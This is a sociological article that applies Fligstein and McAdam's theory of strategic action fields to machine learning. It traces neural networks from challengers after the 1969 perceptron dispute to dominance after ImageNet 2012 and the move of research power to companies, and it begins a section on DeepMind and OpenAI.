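# Strategic action fields in machine learning: AI safety among incumbents and challengers

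## The theory of strategic action fields

A strategic action field is a social arena whose members take account of one another and share an understanding of what the arena is for, who holds which position in it and what the rules are. An industry, a profession, a protest movement or a single office can be one. Two American sociologists, Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam, developed the theory to explain why such arenas mostly stay as they are and how they sometimes change. Fligstein had been studying large corporations and McAdam the civil rights movement when, in the late 1980s, they came to think that they were working on the same problem, as they recall in *A Theory of Fields* (2012).

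Machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples, is an arena of this kind. Its members include people who work on AI safety, meaning research and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. Some of them criticise the leading laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while others work there. Fligstein and McAdam's terms help to ask precisely whether the companies are absorbing AI safety or AI safety is changing how the field works. However, nobody seems to have published a full application of the theory to AI safety, so any reading of a case in these terms is tentative and could be disproved by the evidence. Some cases fit the theory badly.

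### Who is in a field, and where

In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), Fligstein and McAdam call fields "meso-level" social orders, larger than a face-to-face encounter and smaller than a society. Members of a settled field agree on what is at stake, who has power, and which tactics are legitimate for someone in a given position, even if they don't think the arrangement is fair. But they interpret each other's moves differently. People at the top tend to see the field in a way that reflects well on their position, and people lower down tend to develop an opposing view.

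The boundaries of a field shift with the issue. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not normally make up one field, because each watches a small set it regards as peers. Fligstein and McAdam suggest that if Congress proposed to change the tax status of all of them, they would become a single field for as long as the dispute lasted. *The Field of Theory*, their reply to a hostile review of their book, adds that academic disciplines and their subfields are fields too. Machine learning is both a discipline and an industry, so an analyst has to say which one they mean.

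Fields also sit inside other fields. An office in a firm can be a field within a division that competes with other divisions for money, and the firm itself competes with other firms. Whether a group is weak or strong therefore depends on the field being considered. The same people can belong to a dominant company and have very little say inside it.

Incumbents are the actors with outsized influence and resources, and the field's rules tend to favour their interests. Challengers have little influence. They can usually state an alternative vision of the field, but most of the time they conform and wait for an opening. The distinction goes back to the sociologist William Gamson's work on social protest in the 1970s, although Gamson contrasted challengers with "members", and the term "incumbents" became preferred later. Where several groups have roughly equal resources, Fligstein and McAdam expect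 them to form a coalition and run the field together.

Many fields also have governance units, bodies inside the field that oversee its rules. Trade associations are the usual example, but the agencies that accredit American colleges and the firms that rate bonds are also governance units. A government regulator is not, because it stands outside the field. Fligstein and McAdam expect governance units to side with incumbents, whatever their official purpose. Their book describes three ways the units do this. They take over the routine work of running the field, which incumbents had to do themselves while it was forming. They make the rules look natural, partly by collecting and standardising the information everyone relies on. They also build relationships with allies in government, who can help in a crisis.

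People differ in social skill, which Fligstein (2001), in *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields*, defined as the ability to induce cooperation in others. A skilled person takes the other side's point of view and finds an account of the situation, or a shared identity, that makes cooperating worthwhile. Fligstein thought skill may matter little where rules and resources already heavily favour the powerful. It matters most when a field is forming or in crisis, because a skilled founder can then persuade rival groups to adopt a common purpose.

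### Neighbours, the state and new fields

Earlier field theorists mostly studied what happened inside fields. Fligstein and McAdam hold that a field's stability also depends largely on its relations with other fields. Some of those fields are too distant to matter. Among close fields, one may depend on another for money or authority, or the two may depend on each other. According to two of the sixteen propositions in the 2011 article, a field is more stable when it has more connections to other fields and less stable when it relies more on them for resources. These two effects conflict when a field has a rich patron, because that link is both a connection and a dependence. Fligstein and McAdam accept this, and hold that outside allies support incumbents in ordinary times but can ruin them by withdrawing that support in a crisis.

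The state is a field's most powerful neighbour. It alone has formal authority to set rules for most other fields and to declare whether they are legitimate. Fligstein and McAdam treat the state as a dense collection of fields rather than a single actor, and a legislature and a regulator may want quite different things from the same industry.

New fields tend to form near existing ones, and are often started by groups that broke away from them. Governments also make room for new fields, sometimes by accident, when a new law creates something worth competing for. At this stage, members disagree about what the opportunity is. Fligstein and McAdam compare the process to the birth of a social movement, and they think a coalition of groups with few resources can sometimes beat richer ones before the field settles. The more unequal the starting resources, the more likely a hierarchy becomes. Newcomers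 also borrow ways of organising from nearby fields, as the women's movement and the disability rights movement did when they adapted the tactics of civil rights activists.

### From shock to settlement

An exogenous shock is a change from outside a field that disturbs its resources, its legitimating ideas or its ties to allies. The most common shock is a change in a neighbouring field that cuts off money or customers. Outsiders may also invade, and they are dangerous because the field's conventions do not bind them. Rarely, a war or a depression disrupts nearly every field at once. Most disturbances change little, because incumbents have money and allies, and challengers often think them unbeatable and so do not challenge them.

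Except in the largest upheavals, a shock becomes a crisis only through how a field's members respond to it. Someone has to define the change as a threat or an opportunity. An organisation then has to adopt that definition and commit resources to it, which Fligstein and McAdam call organisational appropriation. Finally, someone has to break the field's rules about acceptable conduct. Fligstein and McAdam expect no crisis if aggrieved members keep to the proper channels, however strongly those members feel.

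Their short example in the book is the arrest of Rosa Parks in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white man. Many black people had been arrested for similar offences without causing a crisis. But Parks was well connected among the city's civil rights leaders, who quickly saw a chance to protest against the injustices of the bus system. They persuaded most of the city's black ministers to call for protest from the pulpit on Sunday 4 December, which brought in the churches, the central institution of black Montgomery. They then called a one-day boycott of the buses instead of complaining in the traditional way.

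An episode of contention follows such a step. During this period, members doubt the rules and use new forms of action against one another. Contention can provoke more contention. Fligstein and McAdam cite Andrew Walder's study of Red Guard factions in Beijing between 1966 and 1968. By Walder's account, the factions fought less because their interests differed than because nobody knew where they stood, so they had to answer each attack. New groups also join the conflict. Incumbents usually begin by appealing to the old order, while others campaign for rival accounts of the field's purpose.

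The episode ends in a settlement, a new or restored agreement on rules and positions. Sometimes challengers keep up the pressure long enough to write their own practices into the rules. More often incumbents restore order or the state imposes it. The terms often come from a nearby field, since people who have lost confidence in their own rules look at what works there. The Montgomery boycott lasted about a year, until a federal court ruling ended segregated seating on the buses.

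An episode of contention begins only when someone breaks the rules, which may be some time after the shock. "Settlement window" is this reference's term, not Fligstein and McAdam's, for the whole period between a shock and a settlement, when the rules can be changed.

### Why challengers usually conform

Fligstein and McAdam argue that challengers put up with rules that work against them because they depend on the field they would like to change. Incumbents allow them a smaller share of its benefits in return for restraint, and a failed revolt could lose them even that. Fligstein and McAdam call this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each party's prudent choice leaves all of them worse off. It is perhaps closer to a stag hunt, in which revolt is the best choice for everyone if enough others join but disastrous for anyone who revolts alone. Either way, a challenger needs a reason to think that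 others will revolt too, and a shock can provide one.

Challengers look for small gains by building niches or profiting from the troubles of other challengers. Fligstein and McAdam list imitation, co-optation and merger as the routine tactics of incumbents. A dominant firm can copy a rival's method, give the rival's leaders a position and a share of the rewards, or take over the whole organisation. Both sides can do all this in good faith. A challenger who accepts a post inside a dominant firm may get more done there than outside, and may have less reason to object to the firm's power.

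### How a crisis ends

Proposition 16 sets out four outcomes of a crisis:

1. The old order returns with some adjustments, usually with the state enforcing the terms and usually at the challengers' expense.
2. The field breaks down into unorganised space, because its members cannot find a new basis for order and the state cannot or will not impose one.
3. The field splits into several, whose members no longer compete for the same ground.
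4. Challengers build a coalition and produce a new field. Groups may also migrate, either to an existing field or to empty space that they try to colonise.

Elsewhere in the article, Fligstein and McAdam also sort the endings by how much the field changes. Incumbents may restore order themselves, sometimes by granting concessions or bringing a challenger into the ruling coalition. Such adjustments, they write, "change the field but do not transform it". Powerful outsiders, most often the state, may restore order but impose conditions, for instance by removing discredited incumbents or promoting a particular challenger. The least common ending, which they call genuine transformation, requires both a fundamental restructuring of power and an opposing view of the field becoming dominant.

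Three conditions make transformation more likely: the shock is unusually intense, some incumbents or outside allies defect, and virtually all the challengers unite in opposition. Fligstein and McAdam say only that "some combination" of these helps, so a case that met two of the conditions without transformation would not refute their claim.

Challengers struggle to unite because they have usually built their identities on being different. To lead a coalition, a challenger must offer an account of the field that other groups can accept and that brings them resources, builds on existing arrangements and removes burdens the old order imposed. A challenger much larger than its rivals has the best chance of doing this. One that clings to its old identity will probably fail along with the old order. A challenger can avoid diluting its identity by starting again elsewhere, but the new venture may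 fail and the group may disband.

### Telling absorption from transformation

Fligstein and McAdam use "absorb" only in passing, for one way incumbents deal with challengers who threaten them. A stricter sense is more useful for AI safety. Absorption means that incumbents take in challengers' people, methods or language without changing who holds power or what the field pursues. Transformation restructures power relations and makes a challenger's view of the field's purpose dominant. An observer can look for evidence of each of these two changes separately.

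Evidence about power concerns control of money, computing equipment, appointments and, above all, final decisions when people disagree. A safety team has power over product releases if it can stop them, but not if it can only advise against them, even if executives usually listen. Evidence about purpose is harder to get, because organisations can easily adopt new vocabulary without adopting a new purpose. The most informative evidence is what an organisation does when the old and new purposes conflict and somebody has to give up revenue, speed or prestige, which counts for more than any number of published principles.

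Some cases will meet only half of the definition. A breakaway group may rise to the top but pursue much the same ends as the companies it left, which changes the incumbents but not the field's purpose. Or the same companies may stay in charge while the work they reward changes. This second case fits the theory poorly, because the theory expects incumbents to defend the status quo. Whether a case counts as transformation may also depend on the level and date examined. A team may be transformed within an industry that is not, and people whom a company absorbed in one year may hold real power in it five years later.

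### Values, institutions and change from above

The main early criticism came from the sociologists Jack Goldstone and Bert Useem. Their 2012 article, *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, accepts that groups compete within fields but argues that Fligstein and McAdam use contests between incumbents and challengers to explain far too much. Goldstone and Useem think societies also hold together because people believe in certain principles and apply them at every level, from local dealings to national government. They borrow an example from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. The bodies that accredit American colleges can't tax or do much to regulate, so they rely on member colleges to send volunteers who will inspect other colleges honestly. This works only if the people involved have the right values, and their positions in the field don't explain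 why they do.

On this view, institutions also have aims of their own. A state needs revenue and may come into conflict with its richest citizens to get it. In a democratic body, the governing unit exists to protect weaker members against stronger ones, and the main thing to study is the struggle over whether it continues to do so. Goldstone and Useem also reject Proposition 15's claim that a new vision of a field comes from challengers or invaders. In their view, incumbents start change more often than challengers do. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, launched perestroika from the top of the Soviet state well before any challengers had made an impact.

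Gorbachev is a serious problem for Proposition 15 as worded. The theory as a whole fits his case slightly better, since defecting incumbents are among the conditions that favour transformation. But Fligstein and McAdam seem to have in mind people who desert a ruling group already under attack, and Gorbachev was not deserting anyone.

Fligstein and McAdam replied in a rejoinder. The sociologist Fabio Rojas reported in *fligstein/mcadam vs. goldstone/useem* (2012), a post on the blog orgtheory.net, that the two disputed the charge that their propositions were untestable and said their forthcoming book would deal with values. Rojas found some of this plausible but doubted that they had grasped the points about state autonomy or about elites bringing down a field themselves.

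Fligstein and McAdam keep part of the promise in their book. They argue that people join groups for meaning and membership as well as for material reward, and that even people's preferences generally grow out of what gives their lives meaning. On this view, the members of a field want more than advantage. The argument does less to address the complaint about institutions, because the book, like the article, presents governance units as defenders of the status quo.

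This dispute is directly relevant to AI safety. Many people entered the field because they believed that AI could do terrible harm, so it would be inaccurate to describe them only as competing for position. Analyzing their positions also cannot show whether they are right about the danger.

### Labels chosen with hindsight

Another worry is that an analyst who knows the outcome can always find an earlier shock. If a change becomes a crisis only when members respond to it, the analyst may be tempted to call a change a shock because a crisis followed, and to forget similar changes after which nothing happened. Goldstone and Useem raise a version of this objection to Proposition 11, which states that outside shocks generally destabilise fields. They argue that the proposition is wrong if it means that such events tend to upset fields, because the great majority of fields survive even wars and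 depressions. If it means instead that an upset field must have suffered one of the listed events, they argue that it is too vague, because the list includes "actions of the state" and almost anything might qualify.

Goldstone and Useem also object to one of Fligstein and McAdam's illustrations, in which a state university builds a cancer centre on one campus, the expected tax revenue never arrives, and the other campuses lose an average of 3 per cent of their budgets. They say this kind of reallocation happens every day in every organisation. The complaint is a little unfair, since in the full story one campus president loses his job and another campus closes its college of education, but it does show how easily the term "crisis" can be applied too broadly.

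The other labels have the same weakness. Researchers who worked on neural networks look like skilled challengers partly because they won, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 looks like a shock partly because we know what followed. When the theorist Stephan Fuchs attacked the book, Fligstein and McAdam suggested that field theory could plausibly explain his anger as a defense of his turf. They may be right, but if the theory can explain any objection as a move in a contest for position, there is a risk that no objection will ever count against it.

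Goldstone and Useem's remedy is to specify observable events beforehand and then check whether they occur in stable cases as well as unstable ones. The Montgomery example already includes such a check, since earlier arrests set off no boycott. In machine learning, researchers would need to identify a shock by its effects on money, ideas or allies, not by the contention that followed, and ask whether similar events occurred without causing contention. If nobody can find that evidence, calling an event a shock only marks where the account begins and doesn't explain what followed.

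The same questions then apply to every case:

- Which field is it: a research discipline, an industry, a single company, or an arena of government policy?
- Who held power in it beforehand, and what did that power consist of?
- What was the shock, and which resources, ideas or alliances did it disturb? The answer may be that there was none.
- What rule did someone break, and which organisation stood behind them?
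- What was the outcome, in terms of who controls the field and what it now pursues?

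## How neural networks went from the margin to the centre of machine learning

Neural networks are the standard method in machine learning today, but for decades the researchers who worked on them were challengers in their own field. The field here is the research discipline, together with neighbouring specialities such as computer vision, the study of how computers recognise what is in an image. Neural network researchers lost first to people who programmed computers with explicit rules, who were the incumbents until the late 1980s, and then to a new group of incumbents, most of whom used statistical methods with better mathematical guarantees.

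### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines a large number of simple units. Each unit, or "neuron", multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output that depends on the total. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. A training program then goes through a large set of labelled images and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely, so nobody has to write rules describing what each digit looks like.

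It is hard to know which way to adjust a weight in the middle of the network, because it affects the answer only through the layers after it. Backpropagation solves this by first calculating, for each weight in the last layer, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then uses the chain rule from calculus to calculate the same quantity for each earlier layer in turn. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986. Training networks with many layers later became known as "deep learning".

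### The perceptron dispute

In symbolic AI, by contrast, programmers wrote down facts and rules in a form a computer could manipulate, on the theory that intelligence consists of reasoning with symbols. Both approaches had supporters in the 1950s. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the Perceptron, with money from the US Navy, and the *New York Times* reported that it would soon recognise its surroundings without human training.

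In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can and cannot do. The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", a simple task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, where each input x is 0 or 1. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so no choice of weights can stop the unit from wrongly outputting 1 when both inputs are 1.

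A network with more layers can do the task easily, but in the 1960s nobody had an efficient way to train one. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and funding for the approach dried up.

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research" for *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, and that they had been partly driven by seeing money and effort go into misleading applications. He also argued that readers had taken far more from the book than it proved, and that over half of it was about surprising things perceptrons could do. This only partly defends them against the charge that they meant to kill neural network research, since the book also dismissed most writing on perceptrons as lacking scientific value. Papert was still unimpressed by the multi-layer networks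 of the 1980s, one of which had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn "exclusive or".

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran put less weight on the two men's motives. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes a controversy that closed in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. The proofs could be interpreted in many ways, and in a later article Olazaran argues that the hostile reading became the official one because symbolic AI was gaining money, institutions and legitimacy at the time. The funding record is consistent with this argument. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that a small circle at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research money granted by the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), between 1964 and 1974. Edward Feigenbaum, who belonged to this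 circle of incumbents, recalled that its members also met ARPA officials to help them plan the next year or two of projects.

### A second defeat

Symbolic AI lost its dominance for reasons that had little to do with neural networks. In the 1980s companies sold "expert systems", which stored specialists' knowledge as thousands of if-then rules. The systems were expensive to build and failed badly on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and the market collapsed towards the end of the decade.

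This gave neural networks an opening, and at first their supporters used it well. Backpropagation had just removed the main technical objection. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun trained networks to read handwritten postcodes and then cheques, and at one point his system read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States. But other newcomers did better. Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which represent how a set of events depend on one another and update the probability of each as evidence arrives. From 1992 researchers also had support vector machines, which separate two categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

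Support vector machines were attractive partly because training them, unlike training a neural network, is a convex problem. If the error is a landscape, a convex problem is a single bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill must reach the bottom. A neural network's landscape has many hollows, and training can stop in a poor one. Support vector machines also worked very well on the small datasets that most people had.

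*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the period as a series of fashions. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s because people could see how they reached their results. Support vector machines took over in the mid-1990s, and more flexible Bayesian models became serious rivals in the 2000s. All these methods had fairly similar accuracy.

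Working on neural networks had become embarrassing. Yoshua Bengio, who led a group in Montreal, had to pressure his students to work on them because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers. He recalled in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning* that reviewers did reject them, sometimes with comments like "We don't do neural nets anymore." A French computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun visited the laboratory, nobody wanted to eat with him.

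Some of this was prejudice, but the same researcher said that only about five laboratories in the world could get large networks to train at all, and that the results were no better than those of simpler methods. Given the evidence in about 2000, it was sensible for a student to choose support vector machines.

### How the group survived

Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. The move mattered because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was willing to fund unfashionable work. Cardon and colleagues call CIFAR the group's only source of support. That can't be quite right, since Hinton, LeCun and Bengio all ran university research groups by the 2000s, but CIFAR did give a scattered minority a common programme and occasions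 to meet. At CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), held in Toronto that August, Hinton and Bengio gave tutorials alongside specialists in biological vision. About twenty other people presented their work, including Ilya Sutskever, who was on the team that won the ImageNet competition five years later.

The best-known episode of these years took place that December, around the main machine learning conference, then called NIPS. Cardon and colleagues describe a small rebellion in which the conference refused the group's papers and the group drove participants to a Vancouver hotel for its own meeting. The conference's records suggest something milder. NIPS's *Neuro-Thursday* page advertised a free "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" on the afternoon of Thursday 6 December, with a bus afterwards to the official workshops in Whistler, which ran on the Friday and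 Saturday (NIPS, 2007). A blog post from the time, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, attributes the odd timing to having too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. The claim that the organisers had turned down a proposal for an official workshop comes from a reader's comment under that post. It is quite plausible and would explain the arrangement, but the organisers still let the group advertise its meeting on the conference's website.

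LeCun made the group's case against the incumbents the next day, in slides dated 7 December. LeCun (2007) complained that machine learning theory had never really moved beyond convex models, and that the drawbacks of insisting on them were often unbearable. Some of the favoured methods needed computing time that grew with the square or the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the size meant four or eight times the work. Researchers in speech and handwriting recognition were already using non-convex models because they worked better. LeCun was arguing about what the field should value, and he thought that if a method works and the theory cannot explain why, the theory needs fixing.

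The campaign had some success among machine learning researchers, and by 2010 the conference had an official workshop on deep learning. It had very little success in computer vision. KDnuggets' *Talking Machine* (2015), a summary of a joint interview with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, describes how a vision conference rejected a paper of LeCun's in 2011 despite impressive results. The reviewers did not know his type of network and disliked that nobody could see what it was doing inside. Many had also built careers on hand-designing the visual features, such as edges and textures, that LeCun's networks learned automatically.

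### A score that anyone could beat

A benchmark finally persuaded the vision researchers. A benchmark is a public test with a fixed task, a fixed set of data and a numerical score. Researchers train their programs on one part of the data, and the organisers score them on another part that the programs have not seen.

Koch and Peterson trace the importance of benchmarks to DARPA's frustration with symbolic AI. For years the agency's managers had often lacked the expertise to judge the work they were paying for. According to a history that DARPA itself commissioned, they relied on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at grantees' talks. In 1985 programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in which teams would transcribe recorded speech. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. When DARPA held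 the first contest in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon, which surprised everyone involved. BBN's model won easily the next year, when five more teams competed.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates benchmarks to the late 1950s, though they became popular only in the late 1980s. Others had also found that statistics beat rules before DARPA did. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that by 1984 a group at IBM had a statistical system that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand. DARPA's contribution was to tie funding to benchmark scores when there was little money elsewhere. In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, this looks like a settlement imposed by the state after the old order had failed. One speech recognition researcher complained that it was like being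 back in first grade, but people took part.

The practice spread to other areas of AI, and good scores gradually became necessary for publishing in the leading venues. They were not sufficient, as LeCun found in 2011, because a reviewer could still reject an accurate method for being inelegant or impossible to interpret. Nobody could reject a method on those grounds in an open contest, so outsiders could win by the incumbents' own measure without having to persuade them first.

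### ImageNet, 2012

The decisive contest began as a way to get people interested in a dataset. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Princeton and then Stanford, had spent more than two years assembling ImageNet, a dataset of 14 million labelled photographs. Colleagues thought the idea excessive. Her team estimated that students would need over 18 years to label the images, so she paid thousands of people to do it through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. When a conference gave the finished work only a poster session in 2009, Li turned part of it into a yearly competition, with 1,000 categories and over a million images. Each entry could give five labels for a picture, and it scored an error if none was right.

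Support vector machines won the ImageNet challenge in 2010 and 2011 with only small improvements. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the 2011 winner's error rate as 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever, entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, under the team name SuperVision. It had 60 million adjustable weights, and they trained it for about a week on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games.

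One of the researchers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed described the announcement in Florence that October with great relish, and quoted the error rates from memory. The official results from ImageNet (2012) differ slightly:

| Team's best entry | Official error rate | Rate recalled in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra training data | 15.3% | – |
| SuperVision, contest data only | 16.4% | 17% |
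| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% | 27.03% |
| Oxford | 27.0% | 27.18% |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1% | 27.68% |

The interviewee remembered every team's result as slightly worse than it was, but recalled the gap of about ten points correctly. The official figures also show that the other teams had made no progress, since the best conventional entry of 2012 did no better than the 2011 winner.

By this account, senior people in the room objected that such a method couldn't really recognise objects, and asked technical questions that Krizhevsky did not understand. Li asked LeCun whether the network was fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun cheerfully said it was exactly the same. Hinton later recalled that senior vision researchers began using deep learning almost immediately.

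The theory of fields does not fit this case very well. Fligstein and McAdam expect no crisis if aggrieved members keep to the proper channels, and SuperVision entered the official contest. SuperVision used no new form of action and hardly any contention followed, although the team arguably broke an unwritten rule that vision researchers should understand the features their programs use. The field's other minorities did not unite behind neural networks either. The incumbents seem to have given in quickly because they had agreed beforehand on what would count as better.

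### Why historians date the recovery differently

Cardon and colleagues date the recovery of neural networks to the mid-1990s, while Koch and Peterson put the change in 2013. The dates differ mostly because the two studies compare different measurements.

Cardon and colleagues used keywords to collect 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI from Web of Science, a database covering all the sciences. They then tracked the ratio between the numbers of works cited in the two sets from 1935 to 2005. Neural networks led in the early years, symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and then neural networks led again. The researchers used three interviews with French computer scientists to explain these shifts.

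Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government. They also estimated how fast new papers on five approaches were appearing, using 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI conferences. Work on neural networks jumped in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

The earlier date marks a victory over symbolic AI, which had collapsed anyway, and the later one a victory over other kinds of machine learning. This also explains why Cardon and colleagues report a recovery in the mid-1990s but still call 1995 to 2007 a "colossal winter", quoting an interviewee. The people rejecting LeCun's papers in those years were not symbolic AI researchers. The two studies also use different databases, so an engineer who used a small network to control a factory process could count towards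 the first study but probably not the second. The first study probably dates cited works by when they appeared, so citations made after 2012 may inflate its figures for the 1990s.

Impressions from the time support both dates. According to Communications of the ACM, neural networks were new and exciting to computer scientists in the mid-1990s, but the standard AI textbook gave them one chapter out of 27. 2013 is the better date for the shift in who held power in machine learning, because the mid-1990s revival did not change which papers the conferences accepted.

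### Credit, hardware and strategy

Popular accounts of this history credit Hinton, LeCun and Bengio with persisting with neural networks until others accepted them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led another neural network group in Lugano, Switzerland, has long disputed this version. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he attacked a survey that the three had published in *Nature* in 2015, complaining that they cited each other heavily and passed over earlier inventors. He argued that someone who popularises a method deserves credit for that but not for inventing it, and that a person who unknowingly reinvents something should say so on finding out. He has a point about backpropagation, versions of which date from 1970 and 1974, well before the famous paper of 1986.

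The dispute about fairness also bears on why neural networks won. If several groups had the main ideas, the determination of any one group explains less. According to Communications of the ACM, much of the work went on in engineering and psychology departments, among people who saw their subject as pattern recognition and had never belonged to AI. Researchers excluded from AI could therefore still earn a living elsewhere.

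Hardware is a stronger alternative to the heroic story. LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights and AlexNet had a thousand times as many, but their designs were very similar. In the 1990s LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size, and even with a supercomputer he would have had too few labelled images. The computing power and images came from outside the field. Nvidia released software in 2006 that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations, and by 2009 Andrew Ng and his students had shown that such chips could train a network up to 70 times faster. The internet supplied the photographs and the people to label them. LeCun has said that the old objections became moot once there was lots of data and computers were fast enough.

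This is a reasonably clean example of an exogenous shock, because one can identify it by its effect on resources without looking at what happened afterwards. The 2010 and 2011 runs of the same contest offer a rough comparison. They included no neural network and changed nothing, so the dataset alone was not enough. But nobody felt a shock at the time, and downloads of Nvidia's software fell for three years after 2009.

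Hardware is only part of the explanation, since any team in the 2012 contest could have bought the same two graphics cards. According to Koch and Peterson, other methods could not exploit the cards nearly as much as neural networks could. The cards therefore gave an advantage to the few people who still knew how to train large networks. CIFAR's programme and a few stubborn professors had kept that skill alive and passed it on to students. Cardon and colleagues also credit the group with bringing "a new referee" into the argument, accuracy on real-world data, but the group deserves only part of that credit because DARPA had introduced the same standard twenty years earlier.

 

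Based on the evidence, I think hardware determined when neural networks succeeded and by how much, but which researchers shared in that success depended on strategy. Without Hinton's group, someone else would probably have made neural networks succeed within a few years.

Olazaran's account of scientific disputes is harder to apply here than to the perceptron dispute of 1969. He holds that a winner's technical superiority results from the end of a dispute and so cannot have caused it. This fits the perceptron proofs well, because people could interpret them in several ways. A ten-point lead on unseen photographs left much less to interpret, although researchers' earlier agreement that this score mattered was certainly social. Few goals have a score that everyone accepts, so it is unclear whether AI safety could win the same way.

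### Control passes to companies

After the victory, bigger networks trained on more data kept scoring better, so data, chips and the money to buy them became the scarce resources. A few technology companies had far more of these than any university. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton and his two students had set up in order to sell it. Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014.

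Koch and Peterson report that in 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) together spent at least $20 billion. The gap has very probably widened since. A former research director at the Chinese company Baidu told them that "NIST no longer matters", referring to the US standards institute that had helped DARPA run its contests. Companies and elite universities now produce most of the benchmarks. In an interview with AIhub, a researcher who had studied some 400 institutions said that about 12 of them had created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning. Stanford was among the institutions studied, so the figure is better evidence of concentration than of corporate control.

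Companies had good reason to like the new method. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Benchmarks also favoured it. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, describes a loop in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, where large networks did best, and the networks' opacity made them harder to judge by anything except benchmarks.

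By 2017 the old positions had reversed. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize at NIPS for their 2007 work on training support vector machines efficiently, they used their speech to compare deep learning to alchemy. They said they missed the "rigor police" who had once made them prove things about their algorithms. LeCun was furious and replied that refusing to use a working method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He had made much the same argument in 2007, but now he was head of research at one of the richest companies in the field.

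Among researchers, the rise of neural networks was close to a transformation. The challengers took over the leading positions, and their view that results matter more than guarantees became dominant. The field's purpose changed only partly. Accuracy had been its main measure since the DARPA contests, and most of what it gave up was other things it had valued, such as simplicity and being able to explain a result. Power shifted further than the challengers had planned. Fligstein and McAdam argue that a field becomes less stable as it relies more on others for resources, and academic machine learning now relies for grants, trained models and computing time on companies, one of which had no AI laboratory when AlexNet won.

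## DeepMind and OpenAI, founded over fears about AI

DeepMind and OpenAI began as small groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do practically any intellectual task a person can. Some of their founders feared that AGI could be catastrophic, and they designed unusual legal structures to keep ordinary commercial pressure from determining how people used it. Both organisations are now among the most powerful in AI, and neither structure has worked as its designers hoped.

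For DeepMind and OpenAI, the field is the industry that develops general-purpose AI. It barely existed in 2010, when most academic researchers avoided talking about AGI and most investors wanted to hear about a product.

### DeepMind before Google

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend from his schooldays. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. The three planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

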